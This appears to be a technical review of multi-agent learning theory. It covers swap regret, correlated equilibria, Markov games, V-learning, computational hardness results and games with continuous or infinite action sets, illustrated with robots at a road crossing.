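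Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) found in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* that the delay depends on the smallest probability δ in the equilibrium. The number of rounds needed grows exponentially with 1/δ, and they proved that no better analysis could remove this dependence. A mixed equilibrium with probabilities of one-half therefore takes far fewer rounds to reach than one that rarely uses some action.

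Agents could also play the average directly. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), each agent plays the running average of the strategies its original rule recommends, so its current play is the average. This again requires every agent to follow the scheme. Agents that see only their own payoffs learn more slowly. At the rate given in *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), cutting the error to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds.

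### Swap regret with very many actions

Any low-regret rule can be used to build one with low swap regret. Hartline describes a construction with one learner per action, each of which proposes probabilities for all the actions. The agent plays according to probabilities p, chosen so that picking a learner according to p, and then an action from that learner's proposal, gives p again. The learner for action a receives the payoffs multiplied by p(a), so its low regret means that no single substitute for a would have earned much more in the rounds when the agent played a.

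The bound on average swap regret after T rounds is weaker, at 2√(K ln K/T), because the number of actions K also appears outside the logarithm. With 1,000 actions, guaranteeing an average swap regret of 0.1 takes about 2.8 million rounds, compared with about 350 for ordinary regret.

This matters when each "action" is a whole policy. A robot that distinguishes 100 kinds of crossing has 2^100 policies with a fixed action for each kind. Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and independently Peng and Rubinstein, found methods for such cases. They run low-regret learners at several timescales and mix their recommendations equally. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε timescales, and each additional one multiplies the number of rounds. Pollatos and Marchesi (2026), in *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games*, give the total for N actions as

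T = (c · log N / ε²)^(c/ε)

for some constant c. If c were 1, an error of 1/4 with 2^100 actions would take about 10^12 rounds, compared with more than 10^33 for the older construction. But an error of 1/8 would take about 10^29. The methods make enormous action sets manageable only when a rough approximation is enough.

*The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, by Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (November 2026), shows that when a strategy is a point in a d-dimensional set, rather than a choice from a short list, no learning rule can guarantee swap regret below a certain inverse power of d without a number of rounds exponential in d. In some of these games, even computing a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so correlated equilibrium loses its main advantage over Nash equilibrium, which is that it is easier to compute.

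### Dominated actions and cycles

Viossat and Zapechelnyuk point out that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist entirely of strictly dominated actions, meaning actions that are worse than some alternative whatever the others do. Suppose two robots in a corridor earn 1 each if they both keep left or both keep right, and nothing otherwise. Each robot can also move briskly, which always adds 0.1 to its payoff. If the robots alternate together between left and right at normal speed, each averages 1. The best fixed action, such as always keeping left briskly, would have averaged only 0.6, so neither robot has any regret, even though both would have earned more by making the same moves briskly.

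This mistake produces swap regret, because replacing "left" with "brisk left" gains 0.1 whenever a robot keeps left. Common low-regret rules also avoid it. Under multiplicative weights with η = 0.043, the slow action's weight falls below 2% of the brisk action's after 1,000 rounds. More generally, Viossat and Zapechelnyuk prove that under a large class of rules, including regret matching, an agent whose largest regret is ε plays within ε of a best response to the others' average behaviour. Two agents using such rules reach Nash equilibria in potential games and in games solvable by eliminating dominated actions. An analyst who knows the agents' learning rules can therefore exclude some outcomes that low regret alone allows.

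An agent with low swap regret can still be predictable from round to round. In Hartline's version of rock-paper-scissors, which penalises ties, players who take turns best-responding cycle through the six non-tied pairs of moves in a fixed order. Neither player has any swap regret after a full cycle, but an opponent that recognised the cycle could win every round.

### Exploiting a low-regret learner

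A strategic opponent can also exploit the way a learner adds up past payoffs. Hartline gives a game like the one below, in which the opponent chooses a row and the learner a column. Each cell lists the opponent's payoff first.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

If the opponent commits to fixed probabilities and the learner best-responds, the opponent can earn at most 0. The opponent can earn more by playing Up for 5,000 rounds and then Down for 5,000 against a learner that nearly always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far, as multiplicative weights does. The learner starts with Left, which has a total payoff of 500 when the opponent switches to Down. Left stays ahead for another 500 rounds. The learner then moves to Right, because Middle still has a large deficit from the first half. The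 opponent earns 2 in each of the last 4,500 rounds, for an average of 0.9 per round over all 10,000.

The learner earns about zero in total, and no fixed action would have earned more, so it has almost no regret. But Middle would have earned 1 in every round when the learner played Right, so its average swap regret is 0.45. In a related pricing problem that Hartline reviews, a seller can extract the entire surplus of a buyer that learns this way.

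Learners with low swap regret are safe from this kind of manipulation. Whenever such a learner plays a given action, that action is close to a best response to the opponent's average behaviour in those rounds. The opponent can therefore do almost no better than by committing to fixed probabilities. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) finds that this protection is less clear when agents have private information or move several times. It proposes a different measure, profile swap regret, which does protect learners in such games. *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability* (Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues, 2026) gives a faster way to keep profile swap regret low.

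Low regret by any of these measures does not protect a learner from an opponent that commits first. If robot B always goes, any low-regret robot learns to yield and earns 2 while B earns 7.

### Low regret as a minimum standard

Hartline's 2026 review makes an economic case for low regret despite these weaknesses. It calls low regret "in a sense a lower bound on rationality" because an agent that always best-responds has no regret, but an agent can also achieve low regret with a simple algorithm and no knowledge of its rivals. Algorithms can't reach Nash equilibrium in general, so failing to reach it is little evidence of incompetence. Persistent regret, however, means the agent did worse than a simple algorithm guarantees.

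The standard is also useful for studying opaque agents, because an observer who knows an agent's payoffs can calculate its regret from a record of play. Economists have used it even when the payoffs are unknown. In online advertising auctions, where bids often cycle instead of settling at an equilibrium, Nekipelov and colleagues assumed only that bidders had low regret and worked out which valuations were consistent with their bids. Hartline reports that later work using this approach predicted bidders' responses to changes in supply better than classical methods did.

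But regret holds the others' recorded actions fixed, so it leaves out how they would have reacted to different behaviour. Each of the retaliating robots described earlier has an average regret of 1, because it would have earned 7 instead of 6 by always going if the other had still yielded. A minimum standard based on regret would fail both robots, even though their policies are in Nash equilibrium and earn more than any pair of low-regret robots could.

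## What changes when actions alter a shared environment?

So far, the robots' actions at one crossing have not affected the next one. In many systems, however, an action also changes the situation all the agents face afterwards. A collision may block the road, for example, and a seller that empties its warehouse has nothing to sell the next day. Agents then have to weigh immediate payoffs against later ones, and the guarantees for low-regret learning no longer carry over directly.

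### Markov games

Lloyd Shapley introduced the standard model, the Markov game, in 1953. In each round, the agents observe a state s and choose their actions simultaneously. Their joint action a determines each agent's payoff r_i(s, a) and the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′. An agent's value function gives the discounted total payoff it can expect from each state when all the agents follow given policies:

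V_i(s) = E[r_i(s₁, a₁) + γ · r_i(s₂, a₂) + γ² · r_i(s₃, a₃) + … | s₁ = s]

The discount factor γ is the share of its value that a payoff keeps for each round of delay.

Suppose a collision blocks the crossing. Neither robot earns anything while it is blocked, and after each blocked round it clears with probability 1/2. With γ = 0.9, two robots that always yield have a value of 60 when the crossing is clear. The value of the blocked state is

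V(blocked) = 0.9 × [½ · V(clear) + ½ · V(blocked)] ≈ 49.1

A collision therefore reduces each robot's later payoffs by about 0.9 × (60 − 49.1) = 9.8, which is more than the payoff from any single crossing.

When collisions had no later effects, each robot yielded with probability 2/3 in the mixed equilibrium and earned 4.67 on average. Now that collisions also reduce later payoffs, each robot has more to lose from one and yields with probability 0.92. Collisions are therefore less frequent, and the discounted average rises to 5.67 per round.

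### When the other agents stay fixed

While B keeps to a fixed stationary policy, A still has a single-agent problem, in which the transition probabilities are averages over B's actions:

P_A(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_B(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

A's payoffs average in the same way. A's problem is a Markov decision process, the standard model of a single agent whose actions change its situation. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022) note in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* that A could not do better by remembering past rounds, because B's behaviour depends only on the current state.

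Suppose B yields 90% of the time. At a crossing without lasting effects, A does better by going. At this one, always yielding is worth 56 and always going only 54.1, because going blocks the crossing one time in ten. If learning raises B's probability of yielding to 95%, always yielding is worth 58 and always going 61.5, so A's best policy changes from yielding to going. B's learning has changed both A's payoffs and how often going blocks the crossing.

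Garrido-Merchán shows that if agent B has a memory, the contents of that memory become part of the state in agent A's problem. A therefore has to infer part of that state from B's behaviour.

### Why low regret is harder to achieve

Theorists usually divide a Markov game into episodes of H rounds that all begin in the same state. An agent's regret is then how much more it would have earned in total by using the best single policy in every episode, against the policies the others used.

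In principle, an agent could treat every policy as one action and use multiplicative weights. With 2^100 policies and payoffs scaled to between 0 and 1, the standard bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after about 3,500 episodes. But after each episode, the agent would have to know what every policy would have earned and update 2^100 weights.

Running a separate low-regret learner in each state can fail because a different policy would visit different states. Suppose A can enter a side room through a door that B's policy opens only in odd-numbered episodes. Inside the room, turning left earns 1 in odd-numbered episodes and turning right earns 1 in even-numbered ones. After each episode, A learns what each turn would have earned, even if the door was shut.

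The two turns do equally well over all episodes, so a learner that picks each half the time has no regret. But A gets into the room only in odd-numbered episodes, when left is always better. A would average 1/2 per episode by always trying the door and turning left, but it averages only 1/4 with this learner.

*Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) expresses the difficulty as an exact formula, in which an agent's regret against an alternative policy is the sum of its regrets at individual decision points, each weighted by how often the alternative policy would have reached that point in that episode. The learner does not know these weights because they depend on the alternative policy and on the other agents' changing policies.

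### One rule for every visit to a state

Fink and Takahashi proved separately in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states and actions has a Nash equilibrium in stationary policies. Every such game therefore also has a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator uses the same probabilities whenever the agents return to a state. Such an equilibrium has a short description, but Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding even a rough approximation of one is PPAD-hard, including when there are only two agents and they take turns.

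An equilibrium whose probabilities may also depend on the round is much easier to calculate than a stationary one. In the last round, each state is an ordinary game, and linear programming finds a coarse correlated equilibrium for it. The resulting payoffs become the values for the round before, and the calculation continues back to the first round. A game without a last round can be cut off once discounting has made later payoffs negligible. At γ = 0.9, everything after round 44 is worth less than 1% of the maximum total. A stationary equilibrium has no such starting point, because its values and probabilities depend on each other.

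The hardness proof for turn-taking agents relies on only one agent acting in each state. Correlation then has no effect, so a coarse correlated equilibrium amounts to a Nash equilibrium. Games where correlation matters might therefore have been easier. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) examines games in which one agent controls all the transitions while both affect the payoffs. Correlation can matter in these games, yet finding a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is still PPAD-hard, even with two actions per agent. The result is unconditional if the equilibrium must hold from every state. If it must hold only on average over starting states, hardness for rough approximations depends on a further conjecture.

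Low-regret learning works in these single-controller games because only one agent affects which states the two visit. It produces a list of stationary policies from which the agents can draw at the start using a shared random seed. Drawing policies this way also gives a coarse correlated equilibrium, but not a stationary one, because the seed links the agents' behaviour across states.

### V-learning

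Agents that don't know the game have to explore it as well as find an equilibrium. One difficulty is that the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of agents. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) avoids tracking every joint action by having each agent estimate only how good each state is for itself.

Every agent keeps a value estimate and a low-regret learner for each combination of state and round. The estimates start at the highest possible total payoff, which encourages exploration. In each round, the agent

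- draws an action from the learner for the current state and observes its own payoff and the next state
- moves its value estimate towards that payoff plus the estimated value of the next state, with a small bonus for states it has rarely visited
- gives the same result to the learner, which adjusts its probabilities.

On the t-th visit, the new observation has a weight of (H + 1)/(H + t) in the estimate, where H is the number of rounds in an episode. In episodes of ten rounds, the hundredth observation has a weight of 10%, rather than the 1% it would have in a plain average. The larger weight reduces the influence of early observations, which relied on poor estimates of later states.

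V-learning needs on the order of H⁵SA/ε² episodes to find a coarse correlated equilibrium with error ε, ignoring logarithmic factors. H is the number of steps in an episode, S is the number of states, and A is the largest number of actions available to any one agent. The number of agents does not appear in this expression, and no agent needs to see the others' actions, payoffs or policies.

However, to play the equilibrium, the agents must draw a random past training episode and use the action probabilities they had then, rather than the policies they had when training ended. In each later round, they draw an earlier visit to the current state, with more weight on recent visits, and continue from that episode. All the agents must draw the same episodes, so they need a shared random seed before they start. They must also store every policy they used during training. Opaque agents can meet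 both requirements, but only if their developers agreed on the procedure.

### Can independent play have low regret?

The shared seed would be unnecessary if the agents had low regret while learning, because the history of play would already be an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Whether low regret is possible depends on which alternative policies the agents are compared against.

Suppose crossings never become blocked and each episode has 100 of them. B always yields in half of the episodes and always goes in the other half. If A must do the same thing at every crossing, its best choice is to yield, which earns an average of 4 per crossing. If A can remember B's first move, it can yield once and then do the opposite of that move for the rest of the episode, which raises the average to 4.495. Always yielding therefore has no regret relative to memoryless policies, but a regret of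 about 0.5 per crossing relative to policies with memory.

*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) uses this kind of inference to show that efficient independent learning with low regret is impossible under standard assumptions. The proof starts with an ordinary two-player game whose Nash equilibrium is hard to find, and repeats it many times within each episode. Suppose two agents learn a list of policy pairs, one per episode, and both have low regret. A deviating agent would not know which pair was in use, but could soon infer it from the other agent's actions. If each action ruled out half of the candidates, ten actions would be enough to identify one pair among a thousand. The deviating agent could then best-respond for the rest of the episode.

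If none of the pairs came close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game, at least one agent would gain a lot by deviating in this way, so its regret could not be low. If all agents have low regret, the list must therefore contain an approximate Nash equilibrium, which a computer can find by checking every entry. An efficient method for achieving low regret would also be an efficient method for finding Nash equilibria.

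This argument covers two agents whose policies depend only on the state and the round. Agents with memory could punish a deviation later in the episode and so make it unprofitable. Foster and colleagues therefore added a third agent that advises one of the others on what to play. The adviser receives whatever the advised agent would have gained by following the advice, and the advised agent loses the same amount. Because the adviser can always avoid a loss, the others can't deter it by punishing it. The paper leaves open whether the problem is also hard for two agents with memory.

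These results hold even if a central computer has a full description of the game and sets every policy, provided that the agents randomise independently in each episode. A separate result, which does not assume computational hardness, shows that the data needed for unknown games can grow exponentially with the number of agents. V-learning is efficient, so by these results its training phase cannot guarantee low regret. It reaches an equilibrium only by recombining the policies after training with a shared seed.

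| Form of the coarse correlated equilibrium | Cost of finding it when the game is known | Randomness the agents must share to play it |
|---|---|---|
| One set of joint probabilities per state | PPAD-hard | A new signal in every round |
| Joint probabilities that also depend on the round | Polynomial | A new signal in every round |
| V-learning's mixture of past policies | Polynomial | One seed per episode |
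| The record of independent play itself | PPAD-hard for a record of moderate length | None during learning |

### Slower learning in early rounds

Agents can still learn independently if they can train for a very long time. In September 2026, Yorulmaz and colleagues presented an algorithm that achieves low regret in any finite Markov game if all the agents use it, even compared with alternatives that have a memory. The agents do not communicate, share randomness or see each other's policies. After each episode, each agent receives the exact value of each of its own actions in every state, given everyone's current policies. An agent could not calculate these values itself because it cannot see the other agents' policies.

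Each agent runs an optimistic learner for every state and round, with a step size that depends on the round h:

η_h = η₀ · T^(−α_h), where α_h = (3(H − h) + 1)/(3H + 1)

With ten rounds and a planned number of episodes, T, of one million, the policy for the first round changes about 170,000 times more slowly than the policy for the last. Agents' early actions in an episode determine which states they can reach later. If early behaviour changes slowly, so do the unknown weights in the regret formula, and the learners for later rounds face an almost stable problem. In the side-room example, B could no longer open the door in one episode and shut it in the next.

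After T episodes of H rounds each, the agents' error is at most a constant times T^(−3/(3H + 1)). This rate is T^(−3/4) with one round per episode and T^(−3/31) with ten. With ten rounds, reducing the bound to a tenth takes about 22 billion times as many episodes. The constant is also large. For two agents with two actions each and costs between 0 and 1 per round, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1, a tenth of the highest possible total cost, only after more than 10^46 episodes. Actual learning can be much faster. In simulations of four small games, the amount agents could gain by deviating fell within 1,000 episodes.

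In a second version, each agent sees only the states it passes through and its own actions and costs. The agents keep their policies fixed for a block of episodes while they estimate the values of their actions, then all update their policies at the same time. This version requires every state to have some minimum probability of occurring whatever the agents do, as long as they keep exploring a little. Its complexity has the same exponential dependence on H.

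Because of discounting, the number of rounds that matter grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε when γ is fixed. The number of episodes is therefore quasi-polynomial, meaning 1/ε raised to a power that grows like log(1/ε). This is far slower than exponential growth, but not yet practical. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the agents must take 51 rounds into account, and the power is also about 51.

Yorulmaz and colleagues also proved that if, as seems likely, the hardest PPAD problems take exponential time, then no polynomial-time algorithm can find equilibria of this independent form to high accuracy for any fixed discount factor. Quasi-polynomial time is therefore close to the best possible, although the exact time required remains unknown.

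### Agents that see their whole policy in advance

A mediator can reveal its recommendations one round at a time or give each agent a complete policy at the start, as a traffic coordinator might by sending each vehicle a full routing policy before it leaves. If no agent can gain by deviating from its policy after reading all of it, the distribution of policies is a normal-form correlated equilibrium. This is harder to achieve than an equilibrium with round-by-round recommendations, because an agent can use what it knows about later recommendations to change its earlier actions.

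*Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with a game in which agent 1 can stop and take 5/4 or continue to a second stage. In the second stage, both agents must pick the same option to earn anything. One option pays 2 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2, and the other pays 1 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. If a mediator recommends each option half the time, agent 1 earns 3/2 on average by continuing. This is more than 5/4, so agent 1 should continue if it learns its second-stage recommendation only on arrival.

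An agent that has read its whole policy already knows which option is coming. If that option gives 1, agent 1 does better by stopping and taking 1.25. Stopping in those cases raises its average from 1.5 to 1.625, so the original plan is not an equilibrium.

Anagnostides and colleagues solve this by requiring every recommendation an agent might receive in a given state to have about the same expected payoff. An agent that reads its recommendation in advance then has no reason to avoid the state. The mediator's scheme at the crossing doesn't meet this requirement, since a robot told to go expects 7 and one told to yield expects 4. A robot that read "yield" in advance would prefer a detour worth 4.5, even though the crossing is worth 5 on average.

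The algorithm works backwards from the last round. In each state it tries a grid of possible payoffs for each agent and uses linear programming to look for a suitable correlated equilibrium. It draws the recommendations for different states independently, so an agent can't use its recommendations in other states to infer what the others will do in the current one. The running time is about S(AH/ε)^O(n) for n agents. For a fixed number of agents this is polynomial in 1/ε, whereas the earlier methods for very large action sets have 1/ε in the exponent.

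The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of agents, and the algorithm needs a central computer with a complete description of the game. If recommendations for different states must be independent, the problem becomes PPAD-hard with many agents. It is also PPAD-hard for three agents if the error must be exponentially small.

### Zero-sum and potential games

Two-player zero-sum Markov games avoid most of these difficulties. Shapley proved that each state has a single value, which satisfies

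V(s) = val[r(s, a, b) + γ · Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a, b) · V(s′)]

where val is the first player's equilibrium payoff in the ordinary zero-sum game inside the brackets. A computer can start with any guess for V and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each step multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so 22 steps are enough to cut it to a tenth when γ = 0.9. The equilibrium policies are stationary.

Garrido-Merchán gives an example that alternates between matching pennies, which has a value of 0, and another game with a value of 1. With γ = 0.9, the whole game is worth 4.74 to the first player when play starts with matching pennies. One pair of policies gives that player 6.71, but only because the second player is not best-responding. So a high payoff against one opponent does not show that a policy is good.

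V-learning finds an approximate Nash equilibrium in these games as efficiently as before, and the players need no shared seed to play it. In general-sum games, the equation no longer determines a unique solution, because the game inside the brackets may have several equilibria with different payoffs. Garrido-Merchán also cites a result by Zinkevich and colleagues that two games can have identical action values but different stationary equilibria. An agent that chooses its policy from those values alone will therefore fail to find the equilibrium in at least one of them.

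The other main tractable class, Markov potential games, extends the idea of a potential game from single actions to whole policies. A single function Φ satisfies the following whenever one agent i switches from π_i to π_i′:

V_i(π_i′, π_−i) − V_i(π_i, π_−i) = Φ(π_i′, π_−i) − Φ(π_i, π_−i)

Several independent learning methods reach a Nash equilibrium in these games, but it may be a poor one. In another of Garrido-Merchán's examples, two agents each choose one of three actions and receive the same payoff. The payoff is 10 if both choose the first action, 6 if both choose the second and 4 if both choose the third. If one chooses the first and the other the second, the payoff is −20, and any other mismatch gives 0. While its partner is still exploring at random, an agent averages −3.33 from the first action, −4.67 from the second and 1.33 from the third. Both agents therefore learn the third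 action and receive 4 instead of 10.

Agents often cannot see the full state. *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, May 2026) presents an algorithm for agents that receive only noisy observations of their own part of the state and do not communicate. Each agent chooses its actions based on a short window of its recent observations and actions. This works if old information loses relevance quickly. If its influence halves every round, for example, less than 0.1% remains after ten rounds. The agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium in quasi-polynomial time, which does not grow exponentially with the number of agents.

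The result also assumes that each agent's actions affect only its own part of the state, so agents influence one another only through payoffs. Robots that share a radio channel may satisfy this condition, but two robots that can collide and block the road for both do not.

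## What if the actions are not a short finite list?

Nash's theorem covers games in which each agent has finitely many actions, but many trained agents don't fit that description well. A delivery robot may be able to move at any speed up to a limit, and training can set a network's weights to any values they could have. A language model has a finite number of possible messages, but far too many to list.

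### What can replace finiteness

Nash's proof uses finiteness in two ways. With finitely many actions, the set of mixed strategies is compact (closed and bounded), so a sequence of strategies cannot converge to a limit outside it. Expected payoffs are also continuous, meaning that a small change in the probabilities changes them only slightly.

Irving Glicksberg showed in 1952 that a game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if each agent's actions form a compact set, such as all speeds from 0 to 3 metres per second, and payoffs vary continuously with the actions. One proof restricts the agents to a grid of actions, which gives a finite game with a Nash equilibrium, and then makes the grid finer and finer. Because the action sets are compact, some sequence of these equilibria approaches a limit, and since payoffs are continuous, no agent gains by deviating from that limit.

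In 1965 J. B. Rosen found conditions under which an equilibrium exists without randomising. Each agent's payoff must be concave in its own action, meaning that a blend of two actions earns at least the same blend of their payoffs. The action sets must also be compact and contain all such blends. Suppose two robots, A and B, share a lane and choose how heavily to use it. A chooses x and B chooses y, each between 0 and 3. Congestion lowers the value of each unit of use, so A earns x(3 − x − y) and B earns y(3 − x − y). A's best response is (3 − y)/2 and B's is (3 − x)/2. In the only equilibrium, both choose 1 and each earns 1.

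Concavity can also make learning easier. So and Ma's matrix J had zeros on its diagonal in finite games. Here it is [−2, −1; −1, −2], and the diagonal is negative because each extra unit of use is worth less than the last. Its eigenvalues are −1 and −3, so small deviations die out under gradient ascent. Rosen proved that a condition of this kind, if it holds everywhere, guarantees a single equilibrium that continuous gradient ascent reaches from any starting point. Takashi Ui later showed that the same condition leaves only one correlated equilibrium. But concavity alone does not make equilibria easy to find. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis proved in 2022 that finding one is PPAD-hard for concave games in general.

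### Games without an equilibrium

Suppose two players each name a whole number, and whoever names the larger one wins 1 from the other. If the first player picks evenly from the numbers up to a million, the second can win by naming a million and one. *The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) shows that whatever probabilities one player uses, the other can name a number so large that it almost always wins. In any pair of strategies, at least one player averages zero or less and could earn almost 1 by switching, so the game has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1 (*Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning*, Daskalakis and Golowich, 2021). The set of strategies is not compact because a player can keep shifting its probability to larger numbers without approaching any strategy.

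A compact set of actions does not guarantee an equilibrium if payoffs can jump. In a game that Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published in 1957, the first player picks a number x and the second picks a number y, both between 0 and 1. The second player wins 1 from the first if y is above x by less than 1/2. The round is a draw if y equals x or x + 1/2, and otherwise the first player wins 1.

The first player can guarantee an average payoff of 1/3 by picking 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. The second can keep that average to at most 3/7 by picking 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. Sion and Wolfe proved that neither can guarantee anything better. If the game had an equilibrium, the two guarantees would be equal, but they differ by 2/21, so whatever strategies the players use, at least one could gain 1/21 or more by changing.

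Payoffs also jump when a tiny difference decides who wins, as in an auction that gives everything to the highest bidder. Many such games still have equilibria, but Glicksberg's theorem does not guarantee one.

### Treating a whole policy as one action

A robot that distinguishes 20 states and has 4 actions in each has 4^20, or about 1.1 trillion, deterministic stationary policies. If each policy counts as an action, the game is still finite, so it has an equilibrium in mixtures of policies. But a payoff table for two such robots would have about 10^24 cells. If the robot's action could depend on the last ten states, the number of policies would have more than six trillion digits.

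Network weights form a continuous set, and payoffs are usually not concave in them. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. Setting both weights to 1 or both to −1 gives the same policy, but averaging the two settings gives a = b = 0, a policy that ignores its input. If the original policy has a payoff of 6 and the averaged one has a payoff of 2, the payoff is not concave, because concavity would require the average to have a payoff of at least 6. Swapping two hidden units in a larger network also leaves the policy unchanged, but averaging the weights from before and after the swap generally changes it.

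Without concavity, there may be no equilibrium in which each agent uses a single set of weights. Suppose a patrol robot tries to stay close to another robot, which tries to keep away. Their networks output positions x and y between −1 and 1. The patrol robot earns −(x − y)² and the other earns (x − y)². The patrol robot's best response is to stand where the other robot is, but the other could then gain at least 1 by moving to the farther end of the range, so no pair of fixed positions is an equilibrium.

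Glicksberg's theorem guarantees that a mixed equilibrium exists. In that equilibrium, the patrol robot stands in the middle and the other robot picks each end half the time. The second robot's developer could train one network for each end and draw one at random before each encounter. The theorem also covers networks if their weights are bounded and expected payoffs vary continuously with the weights, but the equilibrium may then require a mixture of infinitely many networks.

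### Local equilibrium

Gradient training compares a policy only with policies close to it, so much of the work on non-concave games uses local equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than ε by moving its own weights a distance of at most δ. If the weights lie in a closed, bounded, convex set and the payoff gradients are continuous, there is always a point where no agent's payoff has a positive slope in any direction the agent can move. If the gradients also change at a rate of at most M, moving a distance δ from that point gains an agent at most Mδ²/2, so the point is a local equilibrium when Mδ²/2 ≤ ε.

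In the patrol game, every position where the two robots coincide passes the local test. Suppose both stand at position 1. Both slopes are zero, and the escaping robot gains at most 0.01 by moving a distance of up to 0.1. But it would gain 4, the highest possible payoff in this game, by moving to −1.

Gradient ascent can also lead there. If the patrol robot starts at 0 and the escaping robot at 0.2, both slopes are positive and equal, so the robots move up together. The escaping robot stops at 1, and the patrol robot closes the remaining gap. The escaping robot's final payoff is close to zero, compared with 1 in the mixed equilibrium. Both training runs have converged, but only because neither included a large change.

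Local equilibria can also be hard to find. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis proved in 2021 that finding one is PPAD-hard even in two-player zero-sum games, if a constraint links the players' choices. In an essay the following year, Daskalakis described non-concave games as a challenge for game theory's next hundred years.

Another approach limits the deviations an equilibrium must withstand. For a set Φ of deviations, a Φ-equilibrium is a joint distribution over the agents' actions in which no agent gains by applying any deviation in Φ to its recommended action. Anagnostides and colleagues explain that for coarse correlated equilibrium, Φ contains only switches to a fixed action whatever the recommendation, while for correlated equilibrium it contains every deviation. In 2024 Yang Cai and colleagues proved that an efficient uncoupled learning algorithm can approximate a Φ-equilibrium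 of a non-concave game if Φ is finite. If Φ contains only certain kinds of small deviation, ordinary gradient ascent is enough over a useful range of accuracies.

These guarantees cover only the deviations in the set Φ. If Φ contains only shifts of at most 0.1, two patrol-game robots that always stand at 1 are within 0.01 of a Φ-equilibrium. If Φ also includes "go to the opposite end", a robot can gain 4 by deviating. The designer has to decide which large deviations to include before knowing which ones will matter.

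### Replacing a continuous set with a grid

Restricting agents to a grid makes any bounded set of actions finite. Suppose an agent's payoff changes by at most L for each unit of change in its own action, and the grid points are a distance d apart. Every action is within d/2 of a grid point, so a deviation off the grid can earn at most Ld/2 more than the best deviation on it. A Nash equilibrium on the grid is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the original game, with ε = Ld/2. In the shared lane L is 6, so a grid of 301 actions spaced 0.01 apart gives an error of at most 0.03. Studies of pricing algorithms often restrict prices to a grid in the same way.

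The number of grid points rises quickly when an action consists of several numbers. If each number lies between 0 and 1 and the spacing is 0.1, three numbers give 1,331 points, ten give about 26 billion, and the weights of a thousand-weight network would give 11^1000.

If payoffs jump, a finer grid may not help. Suppose both players of Sion and Wolfe's game write their numbers with the same number of binary digits. This version is finite, so it has an equilibrium. But in that equilibrium, at least one player could gain 1/21 or more by using one more digit, however many digits both already have.

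### Learnable games

*Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (Hanneke, Livni and Moran, 2021) uses neither compactness nor continuity in its condition for a game to have a value. A game has a value when the most one player can guarantee equals the least to which the other can hold it, to within any small margin. The condition applies to zero-sum games in which one player wins each round and the other loses. If a table of the larger-number game lists the first player's numbers as rows and the second's as columns, the first player's wins form a triangle. The paper proves that a win-lose game has a value unless its table contains triangles of unlimited size.

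Holzman strengthened this result by showing that a game and all the smaller games made by deleting some of its actions have values exactly when the game does not contain the larger-number game. A game that does contain it may still have a value. For example, if the first player could also name "infinity" and beat every number, it would always win.

A game with a value always has approximate equilibria, but it may not have an exact one. Suppose a hider picks any whole number and a seeker wins by naming the same one. If the hider picks from 100 numbers with equal probability, the seeker wins at most 1% of the time, and with 1,000 numbers at most 0.1%. The hider can always improve by spreading its choice over more numbers, so the game has an ε-equilibrium for every positive ε but no exact equilibrium.

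The two number games also differ in how hard they are to learn to predict. Suppose a referee has a secret number and names numbers one at a time, asking whether each is the secret. A learner can answer "no" until it is wrong, at which point it knows the secret, so it makes at most one mistake even if there are infinitely many possible secrets. If the learner must instead say whether each number is less than or equal to the secret, the referee can name a number in the middle of the remaining range, declare the learner's answer wrong, and continue with the half of the range consistent with that. With 1,024 possible secrets the referee can force ten mistakes, and with no upper limit it can force as many as it likes.

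The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes a referee can force. It is 1 for the hide-and-seek game and infinite for the larger-number game. For a finite list of K actions, it is at most log₂ K.

Daskalakis and Golowich used this measure to bound regret in general-sum games with payoffs of 0 or 1. If the dimension is at most D for each of n players and all of them use a particular algorithm, each player's total regret after T rounds is of the order of D^(3/4) · √n · T^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. The players therefore reach approximate coarse correlated equilibria even with infinitely many actions. A good prediction may not correspond to any available action. For example, "always no" is a sensible answer to the referee's questions, but the seeker has to name some number. The algorithm handles this by randomising over available actions.

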